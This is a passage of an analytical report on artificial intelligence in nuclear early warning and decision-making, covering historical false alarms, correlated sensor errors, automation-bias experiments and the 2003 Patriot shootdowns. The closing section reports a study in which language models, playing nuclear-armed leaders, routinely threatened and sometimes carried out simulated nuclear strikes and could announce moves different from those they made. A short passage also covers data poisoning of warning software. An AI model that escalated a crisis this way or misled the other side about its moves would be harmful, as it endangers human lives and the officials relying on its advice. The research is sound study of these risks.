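At shorter ranges, a missile could realistically arrive in under ten minutes. The glider on China's DF-17 missile reportedly flies at Mach 5 to 10 with a range of 1,200 km, which it would cover in roughly 7 to 13 minutes. The flight time is short mostly because the distance is short. Wright and Tracy find that a ballistic missile on a depressed path, with a warhead that manoeuvres at the end, can arrive sooner than a glider. *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives*, a Congressional Budget Office study of conventional missiles,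 likewise found that ballistic missiles with manoeuvring warheads could offer a similar combination of speed and range. A base in Japan or Poland would have very little warning of either type of missile.

Stealthy cruise missiles, though slow, may be the weapon that would shorten an American president's warning most. Blair expected those fired from Russian submarines off the American coast to escape detection for their entire flight. A president would have no time to decide before they struck.

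### Does the time depend on software or on posture?

In Blair's timeline, the deadline at minute 17 exists only to launch the silo missiles before the warheads arrive. American submarines don't face this deadline and begin firing at about minute 35, after the first warheads have landed. Chambers and colleagues explain that silos are unusual because the United States can see an attack on them coming, cannot move the missiles, and has a command system built to launch them promptly. Bombers could probably fly elsewhere if there was enough warning.

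Critics conclude that the time pressure comes mainly from the option to launch on warning. Without that option, a leader would have hours or days to decide instead of minutes. Two proposals would give a president more time without new software. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) proposes that presidents be able to "decide under attack", meaning that they could order a delayed response. It warns that the present rush could lead a president to answer a false alarm, or to fail to answer a real attack. Brown and Lewis argue that a president who wants more time must order the military to plan on waiting days or longer before retaliating with nuclear weapons.

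A critique from the Carter administration, among the papers released by the National Security Archive, accepted that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but held that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so". On that view, an extra two minutes from AI would be a small gain. It could also do harm if it persuaded officials that launching on warning had become safe enough to rely on.

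Chambers and colleagues, however, argue in detail that a country with vulnerable weapons needs the option to launch them promptly. Suppose Russia were certain that the United States would never launch early. It could plan to destroy the silos and the bomber and submarine bases, then demand surrender from a country with only a small force left. That plan looks much worse if the silos might be empty when the warheads arrive. A president who waits might also pass up a chance to destroy an enemy's remaining weapons, which the enemy might then fire. Chambers and colleagues therefore advise against giving up the option to launch early.

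For the United States, the same study gives reasons to doubt how much the option adds. It rates a massive disarming strike as the least likely of the situations it considers, and finds that Russia almost certainly could not destroy a large part of the American arsenal while submarines at sea stay hidden. The remaining benefit is the extra doubt the option creates for a Russian planner, which nobody can measure. Chambers and colleagues drew on 33 interviews, including some with retired heads of Strategic Command, and describe many of their conclusions as subjective. The case for the option is stronger for a country whose weapons are mostly on land and easy to find, because it could lose nearly all of them by waiting.

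A president who plans to wait must still be able to give orders after an attack. If the first warheads might kill the president or cut the links to the submarines, the president is again under pressure to act early, whatever the official policy. For this reason, Chambers and colleagues recommend better protection for the command system as well as the weapons. AI that keeps intruders out of command networks might therefore give a president more usable time than AI that processes sensor data two minutes faster.

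## Would AI make false alarms of attack more or less likely?

AI could probably make false alarms less common, because software can learn to recognise many of the harmless things that look like missiles. But if one program interprets the data from every sensor, the remaining false alarms could be much harder to spot.

American warning crews constantly deal with doubtful signals. During the Cold War, they held conference calls at three levels: a missile display conference for duty officers, a threat assessment conference for more senior people, and a missile attack conference that included the president. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America. They listed only four threat assessment conferences for 1979 and 1980, and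 no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow got into the live warning display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls the popular account, in which someone loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

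Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a report to President Carter, which the White House aide Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed something wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes.

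According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, at least ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off in response, without the president aboard. Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert. But Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that bomber crews went to their aircraft.

The best-known story about this alarm may be partly wrong. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Odom canceled the alarm a minute before Brzezinski intended to call the president. But Forden puts the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have been describing a different night or mixing up two events.

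Brown told Carter that new rules for connecting test computers had eliminated the possibility of a repeat. Four months later, test data entered the warning system as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how a new radar's computer treated a simulated target as real on 5 March. On 6 March an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position, and simulated satellite data went out as real. Staff recognised both errors quickly, and no forces reacted.

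The alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD sent these messages constantly to test the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. About four minutes later the display showed 2,020 missiles, and six minutes after that the Pentagon's screens began to show 200.

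The officers suspected an error from the beginning. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), their display boards also showed the sensors' own output, and there was none. Hart and Goldwater mention two other clues: the numbers fit no pattern a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. NORAD's own screens, which received their data by another route, never showed the missiles.

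The threat assessment conference still took 32 minutes to close. One airborne command post, in the Pacific, took off after NORAD had confirmed there was no threat. NORAD then added a program to catch the error, but the program missed it three days later, and SAC's crews started their engines again. After that, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

Soviet warning satellites looked sideways at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September 1983, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected a great deal of sunlight towards the satellite. The computer falsely reported one missile launch and then four more.

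Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, later told TIME that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50–50. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Ground radar would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, but it showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

Forden estimates that the incident lasted less than ten minutes, but no public record gives a timeline like the American ones. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes documentary evidence about Soviet accidents as virtually non-existent, so historians depend on memoirs and interviews. Accounts differ even on what Petrov did. Podvig writes that Petrov checked for visual confirmation and then reported the alarm to a higher command centre as false, whereas the BBC's *Stanislav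 Petrov, who averted possible nuclear war, dies at 77* says he did not report it at all.

Petrov was probably not the last barrier to nuclear war. Podvig finds that Soviet leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory before ordering a launch. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has explicitly allowed the country to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking. Podvig suspects that the underlying procedure is still much the same. If he is wrong, a similar alarm would be more dangerous now.

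### How much does an alarm prove?

In all three cases, officers rejected the warning partly because a second source didn't support it. A simple calculation shows how much a second source helps. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose an attack on any given day has a probability of one in a million. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in ten thousand. The probability that an alarm means an attack is the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm:

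(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

So even if a sensor sounds almost perfect, about 99% of its alarms would be false. Over 100 million days, it would detect nearly all of about 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would repeat only one in ten thousand of those false alarms, which leaves one. If both sensors raise the alarm, an attack is about 99% likely.

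But suppose the two sensors share software that makes the second repeat the first's false alarm one time in ten. About 1,000 false alarms would then pass both checks, against 100 real attacks. The probability that an alarm passing both checks is real falls to about 9%.

| Arrangement | False alarms that pass every check, in 100 million days | Chance that the alarm means an attack |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10,000 | 1% |
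| Two independent sensors | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors; the second repeats 1 in 100 of the first's false alarms | 100 | 50% |
| Two sensors; the second repeats 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two better sensors, each with a tenth as many false alarms; the second repeats 1 in 10 | 100 | 50% |

The last row matters most for AI. In this example, AI removes nine-tenths of each sensor's false alarms, which would be a great success in any ordinary test. But an alarm from both sensors is far less trustworthy than it was with the older ones, because the two sensors no longer fail independently.

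The example assumes unusually reliable sensors. One false alarm in ten thousand days is one every 27 years, whereas American officers held 78 conferences on possible threats in 1979 alone. The example also assumes peacetime. If a leader in a crisis thinks the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a thousand, an alarm from a single sensor raises that chance to 91%. This reasoning is sound if the leader's initial estimate is correct, but nobody can measure that chance, and a frightened leader may set it too high.

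Sensors could share errors in several ways. One program might merge the satellite and radar data and show officers a single confidence score. Engineers might use separate programs but train both on the same simulations. Or a satellite program's alert might make the radar program more likely to classify a faint echo as a warhead. Any of these would weaken dual phenomenology, even though the two sensors still worked on different physical principles.

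A program that merged the data would sit roughly where NORAD's computers sat in 1979 and 1980, between the sensors and the officers who used their data. Officers caught those errors because some data also reached them directly. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data to all four main command posts as well as to NORAD's computers. The other radars sent data only to NORAD, which analysed it and passed on the results. After June 1980, SAC's duty officer had instructions, under most conditions, to compare the direct data with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers.

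The faulty chip also produced obvious nonsense. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) warns that AI could draw false conclusions that look accurate. If a program turned the same bad data into a neat picture of an attack, with consistent numbers on every screen, officers would lose two of the three clues they had in 1980. Higgins recommends using several algorithms trained on different data and ensuring that the warning system can still work without AI. Using several algorithms would help only if their training data were really different, because two algorithms trained on the output of one simulator would share its mistakes.

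### Training a system for an attack that has never happened

Developers have plenty of real missile launches from which warning software could learn what a missile looks like. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter of about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, most of which officers quickly dismissed. American satellites also detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, according to Forden.

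Nobody, however, has watched hundreds of missiles leave their silos at once while an enemy jams radars and attacks satellites, and a simulation of such an attack contains only what its designers expect. Such expectations contributed to the false alarm in 1979, when, according to Wright, the apparent attack was just the kind that officers had practised for. A program trained on similar exercises, and given only the data on the display, would probably have rated it as genuine.

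Expectations about an attack can also cause the opposite error. Petrov rejected the 1983 warning partly because his superiors had told him that an American strike would be massive. He was right, but software that had learned the same rule might dismiss a real attack of five missiles. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of false launches instead of five, the Soviet Union might have fired by mistake.

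Harmless events vary even more than attacks do. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. In 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, the largest of its type ever launched, on a path like that of a missile fired from an American submarine. Forden is fairly confident that Russia's satellites showed no sign of a wider attack.

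A false alarm in October 1979 is closer to what might go wrong with AI. Odom told Brzezinski that day that one of three radars on the American west coast had reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile (*SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, 1979). Two days later, Odom noted that the software should have been able to tell a falling space object from a missile, and he thought such an object was looking less likely as the cause (*Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, 1979). Hart and Goldwater later concluded that the radar had in fact detected a rocket body about to drop out of orbit. The radar reported high confidence even though its software had misclassified the object. Learning systems can fail in the same way, giving a confident answer about something unlike anything in their training data.

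Government auditors did not expect engineers to eliminate false alarms. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the GAO judged that NORAD could prevent repeats of the November 1979 and June 1980 failures, but expected that radars might again report launches that had not happened, because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Four years later, the GAO (1985) told Congress that NORAD had addressed the known problems but that false events were still occurring.

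An enemy could also mislead the software by feeding its sensors deceptive signals or by tampering with the data it learns from, which is called data poisoning. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), a study for NTI based on interviews with 32 experts, warns that large language models can open new routes to both kinds of deception. Decoys and jamming are much older than AI, and they fool people too. Poisoned data could be worse because the fault might go unnoticed for years and then affect how the software interprets signals from every sensor.

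A government planning a nuclear strike would have more reason to hide it than to fake one, since a fake attack could provoke retaliation. The danger of a deliberate false alarm comes more from a third party that wants two rivals to fight.

### Would AI have caught the old errors?

Supporters of AI in early warning point to the bad mistakes that older systems made. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes three ways AI might prevent them. AI could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 was meant to do this. AI could also compare the infrared signal of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault. The experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed also saw greater confidence in warnings as one of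 the main benefits new technology could bring.

The 1983 alarm is the best historical case for such a filter. A burning rocket climbs and accelerates, unlike sunlight on a cloud, so a program that compared the signal with earlier launches might well have rejected it. But Forden thinks this may have been the first time the sun and satellite had lined up in this way since the system began operating the year before. If so, the program would have had no earlier example of the problem to learn from. The Soviet Union apparently dealt with the problem by launching more satellites to watch the missile fields from a second angle.

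AI would have added less in the American cases. The sensors were working in both 1979 and 1980, so a program that examined their readings for faults would have found none. A program that compared NORAD's display with the raw sensor data would have detected the mismatch, but in 1979 officers noticed it within a minute. NORAD also made repeats of the 1980 error much less likely with ordinary engineering. It added code to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went in, and a screen that showed staff what they were sending.

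AI is more promising for filtering routine signals. Officers held 3,703 routine conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, and Hart and Goldwater report that all followed either a real physical event or a change in how the sensors were set up. If today's crews keep similar records, developers have thousands of real examples of harmless signals. A filter that reduced interruptions would leave crews more attention for serious cases. Brown worried in 1980 that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one, and a good filter would reduce that risk. It might also make crews more likely to believe the remaining alarms, which experiments on how people defer to machines could test.

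Filtering does harm if it also throws out real launches. Hart and Goldwater called the balance between missing a launch and flooding the system with irrelevant signals "a continuing problem". A better program can reduce both problems, but one that simply demands stronger evidence before raising an alarm will miss more attacks. A country that plans to ride out an attack could tolerate a few more misses than one that plans to launch on warning.

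Agahi gives no test results for the Northrop Grumman software or for the other two uses, so she shows what AI might do but not how well it does it. Fewer false missile tracks would be encouraging, but for nuclear warning, testers would also need to know how many real launches the program rejects, and how often it misreads a satellite signal at the same moment as the radar software makes a matching mistake. Such double errors should be very rare, so testers could easily find none in a short trial even if they were common enough to ruin the value of the second sensor.

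## Can a person in the loop catch the machine's mistakes?

A person can sometimes catch the machine's mistakes, but only if they have a way of knowing that the machine is wrong. In recent experiments, soldiers and cadets followed machines less blindly than many critics had feared, and some ignored good advice, but none of these experiments involved nuclear warning crews. In 2003, American air-defence crews who had learned to trust their software shot down two friendly aircraft.

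The officers who rejected the false warning of November 1979 were able to do so because they could see what the satellites and radars themselves were detecting, had a few minutes, knew how to interpret the data, and were free to call the warning false. They didn't need to know what had gone wrong inside NORAD's computers.

Software can take away any of these four things without removing the step at which a person gives approval.

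| What the person needs | How decision support can take it away |
|---|---|
| Independent information | One program merges all the sensor data, and the officer sees only its conclusion |
| Time | The program answers in seconds, and new procedures expect the officer to answer soon afterwards |
| Competence | Officers stop reading raw data themselves and gradually forget how |
| Freedom to refuse | Training or rules treat the program's answer as right unless the officer can prove it wrong |

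In each case an officer still has to press "approve", so a government could truthfully say it keeps a human in the loop. A critic in Responsible Statecraft argues that an officer who approves an AI-generated target is only "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect". That is a fair description of an officer who has only the program's output, but it is too strong if the officer has other evidence, as the officers of 1979 did.

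### What happens when people get advice from a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead people to act on a wrong answer, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it more reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. After most answers they received advice, which they could follow or ignore. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm"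 or a "human analyst", whether the adviser had finished its testing, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When they had AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background in it, and 16% for those who knew most. The figures include switches to the right answer, so they measure reliance on AI rather than error. They suggest that people with a moderate background rely on AI the most.

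In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
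| Predicted chance of following AI advice that was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not follow right AI advice, as a share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% figure understates how often the cadets missed the AI's mistakes, because it includes trials in which the advice was right. The 8.3% figure is more relevant to a warning officer, because it covers only the trials in which the AI was wrong. The cadets followed the wrong advice about one time in twelve, even though they could have checked it against the picture in front of them.

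The 44.4% figure probably exaggerates the cadets' distrust of AI. Kahn and colleagues say they analysed cases in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. But their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524). If the analysis included all of those rounds, many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that the measure can't separate distrust of AI from confidence in one's own answer.

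They suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain why the cadets did better. They still found a gap after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. But knowledge of AI had no significant effect in that analysis, which counts against the idea that AI lessons made the difference. The two surveys were also three years apart.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training". Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But that adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment, so the cadets were trusting a description. A supplier could honestly describe nuclear warning software in the same words, although nobody can test it on a real attack.

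### Do soldiers distrust algorithms?

A larger military experiment found more distrust of AI. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes a study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias.

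A reader of Schneier's blog was sceptical, pointing out that the paper itself mentions reports from the war in Gaza of Israeli operators approving an AI system's targets in as little as 20 seconds. People may well be more careful when researchers are watching. But Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the system's use reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, commanders had decided how much uncertainty was acceptable before operators saw any targets.

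Other soldiers ignored the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those image-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels made a statistically significant difference to their decisions.

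The labels neither misled nor helped the cadets, though some badly needed help. If the researchers used a standard logit model, a common way to analyse yes-or-no choices, their estimates for the clearer version of one scene imply that cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29% when the stranger had a camera. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that the labels might be wrong, which may be why the cadets ignored them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

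Senior officers report more trust in AI that performs better. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges to rate imaginary AI systems in a major war. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust rose from 0.59 for a moderately precise system to 0.70 for the most precise. Officers also trusted AI more when people kept some control over it. Because the systems were imaginary, these ratings don't show how officers would respond to a real warning.

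These findings are good evidence that soldiers don't always defer to machines, but they are weaker evidence about nuclear warning. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which probably made it easier to stick to. In a warning centre, software processes the data first. The AI in the experiments was also often wrong, whereas warning software might be right for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. Good warning software could therefore leave its operators badly prepared for its rare failures.

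### The Patriot crews of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system whose main job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Its computers classify the objects its radar tracks and display the results to the crew as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review.

On the night of 22–23 March, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April, according to The Register (2004), Patriots destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Three airmen died in the two incidents. The computers had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

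The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, identified several failures. Friendly aircraft were supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal, but the equipment worked very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Patriot units had weak links to other radars and command posts, so a crew often couldn't check its screen against another source. The system's operating procedure was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to The Register, the British inquiry described inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

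The crews therefore lacked independent information, and their training discouraged them from doubting the computer. But the Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. Automation bias probably contributed, but it may not have been the main cause, because even a perfectly sceptical crew would have had trouble identifying the aircraft.

The automatic procedure made sense for heavy missile attacks, and it worked against missiles. Patriots engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the Board counted eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success. But Patriots also mistakenly engaged two friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties that month, so the error rate was about one in 20,000 flights, yet nearly one in five of the Patriots' eleven targets were friendly. As with nuclear false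 alarms, even a small error rate matters a great deal when nearly everything the sensors detect is harmless.

An Army briefing in 2003 recommended running the Patriot system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control and recognised that this would require new software, new displays and different training. Telling crews to be more careful would not have given them anything to check the screen against.

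### False confidence without AI in the launch decision

A Patriot crew at least knew that a computer had classified its target, but a president's advisers might not know that AI had shaped the intelligence in front of them. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who used to run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that this could give leaders false confidence even if AI has no role in the launch decision itself.

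Shanahan's argument starts from the number of systems that feed information into nuclear decisions. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and many conventional sensors, intelligence tools and networks connect to them or could. An error in one can spread to others. Shanahan is especially worried about language models, because an analyst may use one to write a routine summary that later ends up in an assessment for nuclear planners without being labelled as AI-generated. He also thinks AI agents would pose enormous risks to nuclear operations, because their behaviour could become difficult to predict or control.

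Suppose an image-recognition program mistakes ordinary lorries for mobile missile launchers. A language model includes the sighting in a daily summary, and another program uses it to raise its estimate of the chance that the opponent is preparing for war. An adviser now has three reports that seem to agree, but all three depend on the same photograph.

Suppose an adviser puts the chance that the opponent is preparing to attack at 10%, and a report of this kind is three times as likely if the opponent is preparing as if it isn't. One report should raise the estimate to 25%, and three independent reports should raise it to 75%. An adviser who counts the same photograph three times will therefore arrive at 75% when the evidence justifies only 25%. The numbers are invented, but the mistake is easy to make when nobody can see where a report came from.

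Human analysts also repeat one another's errors, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects may differ little from past ones. He gives no case in which AI has distorted a nuclear assessment. He also writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into nuclear command. That is hard to reconcile with General Cotton's testimony that Strategic Command will use AI to speed up decision-making. Still, the argument doesn't depend on direct use, and AI is already common in military intelligence.

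Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wants governments to study now how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, because there may be no time to do so in a crisis. Disclosure would take little effort and would help an adviser spot the repeated photograph, but it would work only if analysts knew when their sources had used AI.

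### What would count as human control?

Governments broadly agree that people should control nuclear decisions, but they haven't agreed on what this means. In a SIPRI study, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found no shared definition of "human in the loop", "human control" or "meaningful human control". States also haven't specified which actions must be left to people. One government might equate human control with a human in the loop, and another with a human on the loop.

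Even specialists use the terms for human oversight differently. Lushenko uses "human on the loop" for people who supervise an algorithm's recommendations, whom many others would call "in the loop". He adds that writers often treat "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" as the same thing, and that nobody is sure how to measure either.

Some of the confusion comes from the debate's history. Su and colleagues explain that ideas about human control developed largely in international talks on autonomous weapons, and that applying them to nuclear forces remains contentious. The central worry in those talks is a weapon that chooses and attacks a target by itself, so requiring a person's approval before it fires helps. A person already gives the order to launch nuclear weapons, and the harder problem is ensuring that person has accurate information, which an approval rule doesn't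 do.

A stricter standard, which Lushenko quotes from the scholar Elke Schwarz, requires a person to make an informed decision with adequate information about the target, the system and the context. The system must also be predictable, transparent and well tested, and the person must be trained and able to intervene in time. By that standard, meaningful control over an AI that judges whether a nuclear attack is under way may be impossible, since no one can test it under real conditions. A government could reasonably conclude that such a system shouldn't be used or that the standard is too strict, but the public can't tell which it has chosen if "human control" refers to both the looser and the stricter arrangement.

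### People make mistakes too

Supporters of AI can fairly reply that a person without a machine may do worse. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result. In Iraq in 2003, besides the two Patriot shootdowns, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

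The Vincennes case also shows that wrongly distrusting a machine can be dangerous. If a program correctly identified a rocket as a harmless satellite launch, a frightened commander who overruled it could start a war. Petrov was right to doubt his computer in 1983, but a general rule of doubting computers would not have made the Vincennes disaster less likely, so crews need to be able to tell good advice from bad.

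Training should help, though the evidence is thinner than supporters of training suggest. The West Point results are encouraging but don't isolate its effect. Horowitz and Kahn's results suggest that a short introductory course could backfire if it moved people from knowing nothing about AI to knowing just enough to rely on it too much. Exercises in which the software sometimes fails would probably be more useful than lectures about bias, because they would let crews practice handling failures they might otherwise never see. The exercises would have to run on separate equipment to avoid a repeat of the 1979 false alarm.

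Better displays could also help. An officer who sees "70% likely, satellite data only" knows more than one who sees "attack". But more information can also increase trust without improving judgement. In the Israeli experiment, detailed information made people as willing to approve a strike on the AI's advice as on a human's, which is an improvement only if the AI's advice is good. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs encourage people to check the answer independently, and that poor explanations can make misplaced trust more likely. In nuclear warning, the "70%" would itself come from software whose only examples of attacks were simulated.

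Separate checks are more promising because they don't depend on the software detecting its own errors. One officer could judge the raw satellite and radar data before seeing the program's answer, and crews could be required to explain any disagreement before sending a warning on. This would keep the officer's judgment independent of the program and keep officers practiced at reading the data. But it would take time, and in Blair's timeline the warning teams have only three minutes between the first detection and their report. Such a check would be an obvious step to cut for anyone trying to speed up the process.

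## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Warning software is used to assess facts, such as whether a flash of heat is a missile. Officers can also ask a language model how to respond. In simulated nuclear crises, these models readily threaten nuclear strikes, sometimes carry out limited ones and rarely choose all-out nuclear war. But the results depend heavily on how researchers design the simulation. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost never recommended a nuclear strike in a large set of crisis questions, yet it chose one nearly every time in a game where striking guaranteed victory. We therefore can't use these experiments to estimate how likely AI is to start a nuclear war, but they give good reasons to distrust a language model's advice in a crisis.

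### The King's College London study

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed states. The models were GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more nuclear weapons and the other has a much larger army. Payne wrote seven scenarios: a test of an alliance, two struggles between a rising and a declining power, a race for minerals, a standoff over territory, a threat to a regime's survival, and fear of a first strike. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

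Each turn had three steps:

1. The model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced a move in public (the signal) and chose the move it would really make (the action), which could be different.

The program then revealed both actions at once. The side with the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Once an action reached the nuclear levels, there was a 5–15% chance that an "accident" would push it one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

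The models chose from 30 actions. They saw a description of each, but not the number Payne had given it.

| Hidden value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions and conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals: announcements, deployments, a test explosion, a threat against the opponent's forces |
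| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes, mainly on military targets |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

### What the 95% counts

AI Frontiers reported that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", but King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), describes signals and threats.

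Payne uses the 95% figure for two different measures. In 95% of games (20 of 21), both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling. In 95% of games, at least one side also took an action valued at 450 or more, which he calls tactical nuclear use. That label is slightly misleading, because actions in this range include threats to destroy cities as well as actual strikes. Payne appears to count three occasions when a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so a few games may be in the 95% because of threats alone.

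The table converts Payne's percentages for each model into counts. Each model played 14 times in the tournament, counting its game against itself twice.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signal or above (125+) | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| "Tactical use" or above (450+) | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat to cities or above (850+) | 9 | 4 | 5 |
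| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0 | 1 | 2, both by accident |

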